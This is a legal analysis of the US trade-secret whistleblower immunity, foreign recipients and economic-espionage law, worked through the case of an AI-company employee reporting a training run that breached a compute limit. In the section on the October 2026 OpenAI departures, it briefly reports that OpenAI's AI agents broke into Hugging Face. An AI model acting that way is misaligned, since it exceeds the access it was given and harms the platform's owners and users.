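That tactic failed in *FirstEnergy Corp. et al v. Pircio* (2021), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio. Michael Pircio worked for Clearsulting, a firm that helped the energy company FirstEnergy comply with financial-reporting rules. After prosecutors indicted the speaker of the Ohio House in a scandal that implicated a former FirstEnergy subsidiary, Pircio downloaded FirstEnergy files and gave them to a lawyer, who passed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The companies alleged that he took 57 files after Clearsulting dismissed him.

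The companies sued Pircio but attached to their complaint a letter in which his lawyer said that Pircio had shared the documents only with him and, through him, with government officials. The judge agreed that the immunity was an affirmative defence, but held that the companies' own papers had established it. He dismissed the trade-secret claims under both federal and Ohio law before any discovery.

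FirstEnergy and Clearsulting had argued that discovery might show that Pircio did not act "solely" to report wrongdoing. The judge called this speculation. He added that even impure motives would not matter, since the companies had alleged no disclosure beyond what the section allows. This is close to the generous reading of "solely", and it makes the immunity much more useful to an employee with a grievance.

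The companies also argued that the immunity covered Pircio's disclosure of the files but not the way he acquired them. The judge replied that the Act's definition of "improper means" does not list exceeding one's authorised access. He also thought it would make little sense to protect whistleblowers when they hand over information but not when they obtain it. His practical point is persuasive, but his reading of the definition is less so, because the definition says only what improper means "includes" and may not be a complete list. This is unlikely to matter in the running case, since both employees obtained the records in the ordinary course of their work.

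The Northern District of Ohio contrasted Pircio's conduct with the allegations in *Sorensen v. Polukoff*, a Utah case about suspected health-care fraud. In 2020, the court in that case accepted that the immunity protected disclosures to lawyers and the Department of Justice, but refused to extend it to other alleged uses of the same information, including soliciting patients and encouraging malpractice claims.

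### The burden of proof after 2018

Other employees have been less successful than Pircio at the same stage. In *1-800 Remodel, Inc. v. Bodor* (2018), an employee who had complained of sex discrimination sent dozens of confidential documents to her personal email account and photographed others. A federal court in California could not tell from the complaint whether her reports to a state agency were made in confidence, so it let the trade-secret claim continue. In *Garcia v. Vertical Screen, Inc.* (2020), a former employee had emailed company documents to himself, and a Pennsylvania court wanted evidence that he had given them to his lawyer and taken them to investigate unlawful conduct.

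By 2024 the courts had largely settled that the defendant must supply that evidence. In a client update that year, the law firm WilmerHale wrote that courts "regularly" place the burden of establishing the immunity on the defendant, citing *Ramirez Capital Services, LLC v. McMahan* (Texas, 2021) and *Knox Trailers, Inc. v. Maples* (Tennessee, 2022). Under *Comet*, the company still has to prove that the records are trade secrets.

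The San Francisco employee would therefore want proof of what they disclosed and to whom. A covering letter that identifies the suspected violation, asks for confidentiality and lists the records would address most of the questions the courts could not answer in *Unum*, *Bodor* and *Garcia*. The case might still not end quickly, because a company could leave the letter out of its complaint.

No federal court of appeals appears to have decided what the immunity covers or when a judge should apply it. The Tenth Circuit heard an appeal in the *Sorensen* litigation but did not address the question. Its 30 October 2026 ruling in *Flux Drive Inc. v. Rong*, another trade-secret case, concerned jurisdiction over out-of-state defendants, according to IP Update's *Defend Trade Secrets Act/DTSA*. Trial judges need not follow one another's decisions, so a judge in San Francisco could follow either *Unum*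 or *Pircio*.

An employee who wants the immunity recognised before criminal charges are brought depends on the prosecutors. In March 2024, the federal prosecutors for the San Francisco area started a pilot programme that offers non-prosecution agreements to people who report certain crimes, even crimes they took part in. WilmerHale thought this could change the protection available to whistleblowers. The programme would be most useful to an employee who had helped conduct the illegal run, and only if exceeding the limit was a crime it covered.

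### How many documents an employee may hand over

Employees often copy more than they need. They may fear losing access or not know which documents matter until a lawyer has read them. Courts have been unsympathetic to employees who copy large numbers of documents.

In *Argos USA LLC v. Young* (2019), a federal court in Georgia held that the immunity did not cover documents unrelated to the alleged wrongdoing. A Missouri court took a similar view in *Thermo Fisher Scientific Inc. v. Arthur* (2023), where an employee had kept thousands of documents. Arguably only a fraction of them could have supported his allegations, and the judge did not accept that the immunity covered them all.

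The word "solely" gives these decisions some support, because it is hard to see how an irrelevant document helps to report a violation. But the decisions also make an employee without legal training decide what is relevant before seeing a lawyer, a problem that Menell thought Congress had solved. A better rule might distinguish between recipients. An employee could give a lawyer a broad set of documents in confidence, and the lawyer could then select what the government needed. The statute does not make this distinction, but it permits disclosure for investigating a suspected violation, and reading a set of documents to see what they prove is a normal part of an investigation.

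*Pircio* shows that the immunity may not require an employee to select only relevant files. The companies alleged that some of the 57 files had nothing to do with the employee's assigned work. The judge still dismissed the trade-secret claims, without examining whether each file was relevant to the report.

For the San Francisco employee, these rulings favour handing over only the three figures that give the size of the run and a supporting extract from the scheduling system. The company would struggle to argue that any of this was irrelevant. If the employee also handed over the architecture files, the company could cite *Argos* and *Thermo Fisher*, and might use the extra material to question the employee's purpose.

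### Contract, property and computer-access claims

The immunity applies to liability under trade-secret law. A company can therefore base its lawsuit on the same documents but a different law.

Breach of contract is the most obvious alternative. Levine had warned that companies make broad claims over "confidential" and "proprietary" information that is not a trade secret, and that the immunity does not address those claims.

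In *Pircio*, the judge held that Clearsulting could not sue for breach of contract over conduct that the immunity protected. He referred to the text of the section, but he also relied on its incorporation into Pircio's employment contract. If the incorporation was essential to the holding, an employer that copies the immunity into its contracts may be giving up part of its claim for breach of contract. Many employers do this to meet the notice requirement and preserve their claims for exemplary damages and fees. An employer that gave no notice, or only referred to a separate policy, would have a better argument that the contract contained no such exception.

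Without such wording, the employee would have to argue that enforcing the agreement is against public policy. A federal court in Illinois considered that argument in August 2025, in *UL LLC v. Callington*. Joshua Callington, an auditor, had been a named source for a New York Times article about auditors' failure to detect migrant child labour. His employer, UL, found that he had transferred more than 76,000 documents into his possession and his personal storage accounts, and had given an unknown number to the newspaper. UL sued him for misappropriation and breach of contract, among other things.

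The judge accepted that his statements were a matter of public interest but held that public policy did not protect him from liability for giving confidential documents to the press. According to Arnold & Porter's *Whistleblowing and the Media* (2025), she distinguished his case from disclosures to an appropriate government authority, for which whistleblowers may have some protection against contract claims. The SEC has gone further to protect reports to itself, bringing 34 enforcement actions over confidentiality agreements and other provisions that did not explicitly allow people to report possible violations to the agency. An employee of an AI company could benefit from that policy only if the illegal run also involved a possible breach of securities law, such as misleading investors.

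A company may also sue for conversion, the wrongful taking or keeping of someone else's property. In *Unum*, the judge thought the company was likely to succeed on this claim because Loftus had taken its documents without permission. The claim applies more readily to paper documents than to a few figures that an employee remembers or writes in a letter.

Under its closing rule, the section does not authorise, or limit liability for, "an act that is otherwise prohibited by law", such as unlawful access to material, unless it expressly provides otherwise. Levine feared that this exception could defeat the whole immunity. He suggested that an employer might restrict access in a contract and then treat any breach of the restriction as unlawful. He also worried about the vague and broad wording of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers.

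Courts have since reduced that risk but not removed it. In *Bodor*, the court denied the employee's motion to dismiss a claim under the computer-access law. In *Pircio*, the judge dismissed such a claim because misusing access the employee already had was not hacking. Three months later, the Supreme Court took a similarly narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*. It held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not when they have a bad reason for opening files they are allowed to see.

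An employee who exports the run logs from a system they use every day at work is therefore unlikely to break the federal law, but one who borrows a colleague's password to reach them probably does, and the immunity would not protect them. State computer laws may prohibit more. The judge in *Pircio* left the companies free to pursue a claim under Ohio's statute in state court.

### What the company can win

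If the immunity fails, a court can award the owner damages under the federal Act for actual loss and for any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss, or it can instead order the employee to pay a reasonable royalty for the unauthorised disclosure. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award attorney fees and exemplary damages of up to twice that amount. In extraordinary circumstances, it can have officers seize property before the employee knows about the case.

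The damages might be modest if an official had kept the records secret, because the employee would have gained nothing and no rival would have learned anything. A developer might claim the fine it paid for breaking the compute limit as a loss, but a court would have good reason to attribute the fine to the breach instead of the report. The employee's legal bills could well exceed the damages. The Act lets a court make the company pay those bills if it brought its claim in bad faith, and Menell thought Unum should have paid Loftus's.

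An injunction can do more to prevent a report from succeeding. In *Unum*, the judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court and destroy every copy. Loftus could not give them to any third party without the court's permission. He and his lawyer also had to state under oath whether anyone else had received them, and in what circumstances. Menell objected that the order stopped Loftus from taking the evidence to the government and gave Unum advance notice of what an investigation might find. An employee in San Francisco who faced the same order before reaching the Department of Commerce would have to ask a judge for permission to report, and the company could oppose the request.

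## Foreign governments and treaty bodies as recipients under the US immunity

The US immunity almost certainly does not apply if the San Francisco employee sends the compute records to the treaty secretariat, an Irish regulator or the European Commission's AI Office instead of the US Department of Commerce. There appears to be no published ruling on a foreign recipient, though an obscure trial decision may have been missed. For now, the answer depends on the statute's wording, history and purpose.

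### The case against coverage

The U.S. Code gives immunity for a disclosure to "a Federal, State, or local government official". American statutes routinely use this phrase for the three levels of American government, and an Irish ministry belongs to none of them. "State" also appears earlier in the same sentence, which removes liability under "any Federal or State trade secret law". If the word included foreign countries, Congress would have tried to cancel liability under the trade-secret laws of Ireland and China. Judges normally give a word the same meaning throughout a sentence, so "State" should mean an American state in both places.

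The wording that Congress replaced in 2016 was even clearer, because it covered reports to governmental bodies "of the United States, a State, or a political subdivision of a State". An employee could argue that Congress widened the list by dropping "of the United States", but Congress kept almost the same phrase in the neighbouring subsection, which exempts the lawful activities of American governments. The sponsors' statements that Menell quotes on the CLS Blue Sky Blog are about employers who intimidate whistleblowers or accuse them of theft, and do not mention foreign governments.

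The offence of economic espionage, in the same chapter as the immunity, refers to a "foreign government, foreign instrumentality, or foreign agent", and the chapter defines a foreign agent to include any officer or employee of a foreign government. Congress could have used those words in section 1833(b) to protect disclosures to foreign officials. The omission is unlikely to be an oversight, since the chapter's longest prison terms are for people who take or pass on secrets to benefit those same recipients.

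The section's closing rule is a further obstacle to extending the immunity to foreign officials. It preserves any liability that the section does not expressly remove, so a judge who extended the immunity by implication would have to explain how that fits with "expressly".

The purpose of the immunity also favours the narrow reading, though less decisively. Menell's theory depends on the recipient having a legal duty to keep the secret, and the duties he had in mind for officials come from state and federal law. For example, one federal statute makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal, without legal authority, trade secrets they learn through their work, but it does not bind an Irish regulator or a treaty inspector.

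However, many foreign officials have similar duties under their own law. The EU treaties require Commission officials to keep business information confidential even after they leave their posts. Under Menell's theory alone, the AI Office might be a safer recipient than a small American town's clerk, who already qualifies. But Congress listed recipients by office rather than including everyone with a duty of secrecy.

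### "State" and "indirectly"

The simplest argument for coverage is very weak. It relies on the chapter not defining "State", which in international law means a country, but the rest of the statutory sentence makes the American meaning plain. The Dublin colleague could argue that an Irish regulator is "local" to someone who works in Ireland, but this fails for the same reason.

In a criminal case, the employee could also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve serious ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It would help more with the statute's undefined terms, such as "attorney", than with the list of officials, which is hardly ambiguous.

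The treaty itself might help the employee. Since *Murray v. The Charming Betsy* (1804), American courts have tried not to read a statute in a way that conflicts with international law if another reading is possible. If the treaty required its members to let individuals report to the secretariat, the employee could ask the judge to read the immunity consistently with that obligation. The statute's wording would still have to allow that reading. If the treaty only set a limit and created a secretariat, reading the immunity to exclude reports to the secretariat would not conflict with it.

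The immunity also allows a disclosure to reach an official "indirectly". If the treaty requires the secretariat to notify the government concerned whenever it suspects a breach, the employee could argue that disclosing the records to the secretariat is an indirect disclosure to the Department of Commerce. This argument is better than the one about "State", because an American official would receive the records. In *Pircio*, the files also reached the government through someone else.

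But the go-between in *Pircio* was a lawyer, and the section separately allows lawyers to receive trade secrets. The secretariat has no such status, and it would use the records for its own inquiry as well as forward them. A judge might accept it as a go-between if it only passed on a sealed package, but that would be of little use to an employee who wanted the secretariat to investigate.

The word "indirectly" does not cover a transfer in the opposite direction. If the employee reports to the Department of Commerce and an official there later sends the records to the secretariat, the immunity protects the employee's report but does not govern what the official may do with the records.

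Some people at a treaty body's headquarters may still qualify as recipients. An American diplomat posted there is a federal official, so the employee could report to the diplomat in confidence. An American citizen who works for the secretariat would ordinarily not be a federal official.

### Foreign lawyers

The employee has a much better argument that the immunity covers disclosure to a foreign lawyer. The section refers to "an attorney" without requiring an American licence, and the words "Federal, State, or local" describe only the government official. An Irish solicitor has a professional duty of confidentiality, so the disclosure also fits Menell's theory. American courts apply attorney–client privilege, which keeps legal advice out of evidence, to many communications with foreign lawyers.

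The company could reply with *Small v. United States* (2005). Federal law barred people convicted "in any court" of a serious crime from possessing guns, and Gary Small had bought one in Pennsylvania after being convicted in Japan of trying to smuggle firearms. The Supreme Court held that "any court" meant only American courts, reasoning that Congress generally legislates with domestic concerns in mind. On that assumption, "an attorney" would mean an American attorney.

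*Small* is not a close match, however. The Court worried that foreign convictions might punish conduct that is legal in the United States, or come from unfair legal systems. A court has no similar reason to distrust an Irish solicitor who advises an employee about Irish law, so it would probably accept a disclosure to one.

The protection would cover consulting the solicitor and little else. If the solicitor sent the records to the secretariat on the employee's instructions, a judge would probably treat that as the employee's own disclosure. The section covers indirect disclosures only when they reach an official it lists.

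Read literally, "an attorney" could include the secretariat's own legal adviser, who owes a duty of confidentiality to the secretariat and so would be free, and probably obliged, to share the records with it. The same reading would include a lawyer who works for a rival AI developer, and Congress is very unlikely to have meant to protect disclosures to that lawyer.

### Filings in foreign courts and international tribunals

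The immunity for sealed filings "in a lawsuit or other proceeding" does not list permitted recipients, and a case in an Irish court is a lawsuit in the ordinary sense.

The argument is most attractive when the employee did not choose the court. Suppose the company sues the Dublin colleague in Ireland, and the colleague files the compute records confidentially in defence. If the company then sued in California over that filing, it would be trying to punish the colleague for answering its own lawsuit. The EU directive requires courts to protect trade secrets during such cases, which serves the same purpose as a seal. An American judge could reasonably apply the immunity here, although *Small* makes the outcome uncertain.

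Congress has also referred to foreign proceedings explicitly when it meant to include them. Another federal statute lets American courts order people to produce evidence for use in "a foreign or international tribunal". Section 1833(b) has no such words, and its heading refers only to "a court filing".

Individuals often cannot bring a case before an international tribunal. Only states can be parties before the International Court of Justice, for instance. An employee who emails the records to a secretariat's compliance office has not filed them in any proceeding, even if the office later opens an investigation.

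The employee might cite *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), in which the Supreme Court treated the European Commission as a tribunal when it decides competition complaints. But that case concerned the statute on gathering evidence for use abroad, which expressly covers foreign tribunals. The "other proceeding" argument is therefore weak for the secretariat in the running case. It would be stronger if the treaty gave individuals a formal complaints procedure with enforceable secrecy rules.

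### Treaty breaches and foreign law as a "violation of law"

Even a disclosure to an American official or a lawyer is immune only if it is made to report or investigate "a suspected violation of law", unless it is made in a sealed filing. Whether the running case meets this condition depends on where the compute limit is binding.

| Where the limit is binding | What the employee would be reporting | Is it a "violation of law"? |
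|---|---|---|
| An Act of Congress | The company's breach of US law | Yes |
| A treaty that binds companies directly and needs no Act of Congress | The company's breach of the treaty | Probably |
| A treaty that binds only states | The failure of the United States to keep its promise | Doubtful |
| An Irish statute that covers the run, but no US law | The company's breach of Irish law | Arguably |

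The leading case on unimplemented treaties is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). José Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas. The International Court of Justice had found that the United States broke a treaty by failing to tell him and other Mexicans that they could contact their consulate. It ruled that American courts had to review their cases. The Supreme Court accepted that this judgment bound the United States internationally. But it held that Texas courts did not have to obey the judgment, because the relevant treaties did not take effect as domestic law by themselves and Congress had not passed a law to implement them.

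An employee could argue that *Medellín* concerned whether a court must enforce a treaty, and that an international obligation is still law even if US courts cannot enforce it. Section 1833(b) also does not specify who must have committed the violation. The employee might therefore report to the Department of Commerce that the company's training run had put the United States in breach of a treaty.

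This argument is possible but not strong. The section is about wrongdoing that officials can investigate, and an official has little to investigate if no law prohibited the company's conduct. If only the treaty applied, the United States would be in breach, not the company.

The word "suspected" might protect some employees who misunderstand the treaty, because someone who honestly believes that the limit already binds companies does suspect a violation. But a judge might be reluctant to protect mistakes about what the law is, since that would leave an employee who knows that Congress never implemented the treaty worse off than one who doesn't. The employee might do better to look for a violation of ordinary US law. For example, if the company had knowingly given a federal agency a false figure for the size of the run, that could itself be a crime.

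The case for counting violations of foreign law is stronger. Congress put "Federal or State" before "trade secret law" but did not limit "violation of law" in the same way. It also dropped the 1996 requirement that the recipient have "lawful authority" over the violation, which had tied the exception to laws that American authorities could enforce. Judges have also not confined the immunity to classic whistleblowing, as Foley & Lardner noted in discussing *Christian*.

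*Pasquantino v. United States* (2005) also offers some support. The defendants had smuggled liquor into Canada to avoid Canadian taxes, and the Supreme Court held that this could be fraud under an American statute. A federal statute can therefore take account of a breach of foreign law without mentioning foreign law. The company would answer that the immunity exists to help American authorities enforce American law. The employee has the stronger textual argument, but only for a report to an American official or a lawyer. An Irish regulator is not a permitted recipient, even if the employee proves a breach of Irish law.

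### The older public-policy privilege

Levine, writing on Freedom to Tinker, called the immunity "narrow, but potentially useful". An employee it does not cover may still have a defence under the older common law.

The best-known statement of that law is in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995). The institute is a private organisation of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow its restatements, which summarise American case law, but do not have to. The 1995 Restatement's commentary recognises a privilege to disclose a trade secret in some circumstances, particularly when the information concerns public health or safety, a crime or tort, or another matter of substantial public concern.

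Unlike the immunity, this privilege has no list of recipients. An employee could rely on it after reporting to a treaty secretariat, an Irish regulator or even a journalist. It also covers dangerous conduct that breaks no law, so it would matter less if a treaty had not been implemented. The San Francisco employee would do reasonably well on the factors judges weigh, because the employee obtained the records at work and disclosed them to show that a run exceeded an agreed safety limit. A judge would be far less sympathetic if the recipient were a hostile intelligence service or the file included the model's architecture.

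It is unclear how much protection the privilege gives in practice. Menell described the public-policy exception as "amorphous". Varadarajan (2014) went further in the *Fordham Law Review*, arguing that trade-secret law lacks clear limiting doctrines and makes no allowance for a departing employee who discloses public health risks. An employee would therefore be unwise to expect a court to find such an allowance quickly.

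The privilege is also weaker when the company sues under both state and federal law. The employee can still raise it against the state claim, because the 2016 federal Act did not displace state law, but the Act itself contains no such privilege. A judge could read the privilege into the Act, since its definition of misappropriation closely follows the model law behind most state statutes. The company would respond that Congress already chose which whistleblowers to protect in section 1833(b). That response is hard to rebut when the recipient is foreign, because Congress did not include foreign recipients in that section.

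California's statutes do not fill the gap. Section 1060 of the state's Evidence Code lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it in court unless the refusal would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice. Secrecy is therefore not absolute under state law, but the section concerns what a court can require as evidence and does not permit an employee to send records abroad.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, is closer to the running case. It prohibits large developers from retaliating against certain safety employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 itself. The only outside recipients it names are the state's attorney general and federal authorities, so this law, though written specifically for AI, also leaves out foreign and international bodies.

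### The OpenAI departures of October 2026

The immunity also leaves out private safety organisations, even ones that a developer has invited to examine its models. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had parted ways with three employees. In a statement to CBS News, it accused them of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the employees had given company details, some of them about how OpenAI builds its systems, to an outside group that tests AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information*, 2026).

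The three were Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, both safety researchers, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager. They deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR, though he said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, according to the researchers' joint letter.

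OpenAI has not given a detailed public explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of violations, without linking the firings to METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had accessed an executive's email, which she said the company had allowed her to do for recruiting.

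A later account, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), points to a different recipient. It reports that OpenAI allegedly fired the three after finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom.

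Neither METR nor Redwood is a government official or an attorney, so the immunity would not cover a disclosure that went no further than either of them. For METR, consent would matter more. Misappropriation requires a disclosure without the owner's permission, and OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate, so Korbak would not need an exception if he shared only what his role allowed. If he shared more, he would have to rely on the public-policy privilege or argue that METR was passing the information to an American official, which nothing in the public accounts suggests.

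The same reasoning would apply if a treaty body hired private experts to inspect developers. An employee who answered the experts' questions with the company's permission would be safe, but one who secretly gave them extra logs would not have the US immunity.

Press reports mention no trade-secret suit against any of the three. OpenAI could dismiss them without suing, so no judge has had to decide whether the information was secret, who received it or why.

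## When a disclosure abroad becomes economic espionage

If the San Francisco employee sends the compute records to an Irish regulator or the treaty secretariat and no exception applies, the company can sue and federal prosecutors can bring charges. An employee who wants no money probably does not commit the lesser of the two possible offences, ordinary theft of trade secrets, but may still commit the more serious one, economic espionage.

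### The two offences compared

Sections 1831 and 1832 of the U.S. Code prohibit almost the same acts: stealing a trade secret, copying or communicating one without authorisation, and knowingly receiving a stolen one. Lawful access is therefore not a defence to either charge. An employee who is allowed to read run logs at work may still have no authorisation to send them to a foreign ministry.

The sections differ mainly in what the defendant must intend or know.

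| | Economic espionage (section 1831) | Theft of trade secrets (section 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent or knowledge | Intent |
| Injury to the owner | Not an element | The defendant must intend or know that the offence will injure the owner |
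| Link to commerce | Not an element | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for it |
| Maximum for an individual | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and, ordinarily, $250,000 |
| Maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

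Prosecutors could probably prove injury under section 1832. According to a 1996 House committee report, it is enough that the defendant was practically certain of causing the owner some disadvantage, and the employee expects the company to face an investigation. A defence lawyer could reply that the injury must result from losing the secret, whereas a penalty for an illegal training run results from the run itself.

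Economic benefit is the harder element to prove. The defendant must intend to convert the secret itself to somebody's economic benefit, but the employee is not selling anything, and the secretariat will not use the records to build a model. A prosecutor might point out that an Irish regulator could fine the company, but reporting a breach still does not easily fit the requirement. The prosecutor's argument would be much stronger if the employee had asked the regulator for a reward.

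Under section 1831, it is enough that the employee knows a foreign government will benefit, even if the employee does not want it to.

Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies, so the employee could commit a crime even if the records never reached Dublin. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that prosecutors who charge an attempt or conspiracy under section 1832 need not prove that the information was a trade secret. Section 1831 uses the same wording. An employee who sent only the chip count might therefore face an attempt charge if they had believed the figure was secret, even if they later argued that outsiders could have estimated it.

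### Whether learning of a treaty breach is a benefit

In the 1996 House report, "benefit" in section 1831 has a broad meaning that includes reputational, strategic and tactical advantages. Judge Vince Chhabria of the federal court in San Francisco relied on that legislative history in 2025 in the prosecution of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets for Chinese* (2025), he contrasted the word with the "economic" benefit that section 1832 requires. He also held that a foreign government need not have sponsored the theft or received the secret.

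The appellate cases are consistent with this reading but do not test its limits. In *United States v. Chung* (2011), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of an aerospace engineer who had kept a large collection of Boeing documents at home. The charges concerned possession, and the court inferred his intent largely from his long history of contacts with Chinese officials. In *United States v. Liew* (2017), the same court upheld the economic-espionage convictions of Walter Liew, who had sold Chinese state-controlled companies DuPont's process for making a white pigment. The appeal mostly concerned whether the process was still secret. In both cases the technology itself was valuable to the foreign state, so the court did not have to decide whether evidence of wrongdoing can be a benefit.

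Prosecutors would have a good argument that revealing a breach of a treaty limit to a foreign government can benefit that government. It could press the United States for concessions, or use the breach as an excuse to exceed the limit itself. Those are tactical and strategic advantages, even if nobody in that government could use the disclosed records to train a model.

A state that receives information it was owed under a treaty is better off than one that does not, although the employee could argue, with some moral force, that a state gains nothing by learning what it was entitled to know. Under the statute, it also does not matter whether the United States benefits from the disclosure too, as it might if it had joined the treaty because it wanted all the parties to comply.

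A better answer relies on Chhabria's other point in 2025, that prosecutors had to prove an intended or known benefit to the Chinese government, not just to "China as a country". An employee who reports an unsafe training run may intend to protect the public in Ireland and everywhere else without intending to help the Irish state. But this argument is weaker on knowledge than on intent, because someone who hands evidence to a ministry usually knows that the ministry will find it useful.

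The employee's choice of records matters here too. If it included the architecture files, a jury would easily see the benefit to a foreign government that wanted its own developers to catch up.

### Whether a treaty secretariat is a foreign instrumentality

An Irish regulator is part of a foreign government, so section 1831 applies to benefits it receives. The section would apply to benefits received by a treaty secretariat only if the secretariat were a "foreign instrumentality", which section 1839 defines as an organisation that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates.

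The definition of a foreign instrumentality covers much more than government ministries. In 2020 the Justice Department announced the conviction of Hao Zhang, an engineer who had plotted with Tianjin University to take trade secrets from two American companies. The definition is also broader than the one in the federal statute on sovereign immunity. According to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, the Ninth Circuit held that certain Chinese state-owned companies in the Pangang group, Liew's customers, did not meet that statute's definition. Prosecutors had nevertheless charged them with economic espionage.

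A prosecutor would argue that the member states "sponsor" the secretariat by funding it. The definition uses the singular "a foreign government," but under a general rule of interpretation, a singular word in a federal statute can include the plural unless the context indicates otherwise.

The arguments against treating the secretariat as an instrumentality are stronger. In the running case, the United States is a member, and no foreign government or group of governments necessarily runs the organisation. Officials of treaty bodies commonly have to promise not to take instructions from any government. The senators who managed the 1996 bill explained that the test for a company was whether a foreign government directed its activities in practice. An independent secretariat would not meet that test.

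Congress has also named international organisations when it wanted a statute to cover them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, originally covered officials of foreign governments and their instrumentalities. In 1998 Congress added officials of "a public international organization", an addition that would have been unnecessary if the Act already covered them. The European Commission's AI Office could rely on much the same arguments, because EU law requires the Commission to be independent of the member states.

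A court would therefore probably hold that the secretariat is not a foreign instrumentality. The employee could still fall under section 1831, which does not require the beneficiary to be the recipient. If the treaty required the secretariat to report every suspected breach to its members, the employee would know that foreign governments would learn of this one. It could also matter who opens the file, because section 1839 counts a delegate or representative of a foreign government as a "foreign agent", and that might describe an inspector lent to the secretariat by a national ministry.

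### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its supercomputing data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, between May 2022 and April 2023 he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information about how those data centres train and run large AI models. The pages described Google's custom chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

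He copied text from internal documents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, by the government's count, he transferred 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China's computing infrastructure reach an international level. He downloaded the files to his own computer that December, less than two weeks before he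 resigned.

Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024. A second indictment in February 2025 divided the material into seven categories of trade secrets and charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each. After an 11-day trial, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The FBI called it the first conviction on AI-related economic-espionage charges.

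The espionage convictions stood for less than seven months. When Chhabria let the charges go to trial, he called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government instead of himself. At a hearing in June 2026, he pressed prosecutors on timing. Their best evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies came from September and October 2023, months after Ding finished uploading the files. The prosecutors replied that Ding had conceived the plan by 2022 and that the December download was part of the same crime. Chhabria doubted both answers, and he did not think the prosecutors had presented the download to the jury as a separate theft.

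On 29 June, Judge Chhabria refused to overturn former Google engineer Ding's theft convictions and left the espionage counts for a later ruling (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). On 20 August, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts because there was not enough evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria called it a rare trial in which the government had won a conviction without sufficient evidence of one element (Miller, *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, 2026).

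On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, with nearly $190,000 in restitution. By comparison, Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count of trade-secret theft involving missile-detection technology, was sentenced to 46 months, according to the Justice Department. Ding was appealing by October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

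On 19 October, after the acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities in the network of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up investor. It did not need an espionage conviction to do so. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) explains that the law behind the sanctions covers foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets.

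### How Ding differs from a whistleblower

Ding took the designs of a system to build another one, and he reported no wrongdoing. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that Ding "went on a marketing spree" with the technology. By contrast, the employee in the running example gives a few figures about one training run to a body responsible for checking it and asks for nothing in return.

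These differences all help the employee against a charge of ordinary trade-secret theft. Ding's pitches to investors were evidence of the economic purpose that section 1832 requires, and the employee has no such purpose.

The economic espionage charges against Ding failed because prosecutors could not connect his theft to a government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observed that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government. An employee who writes to an Irish ministry creates the connection to a government by doing so. The employee's covering letter would help prove the US immunity after a report to the Department of Commerce, but it would be the prosecution's best evidence after a report to the ministry.

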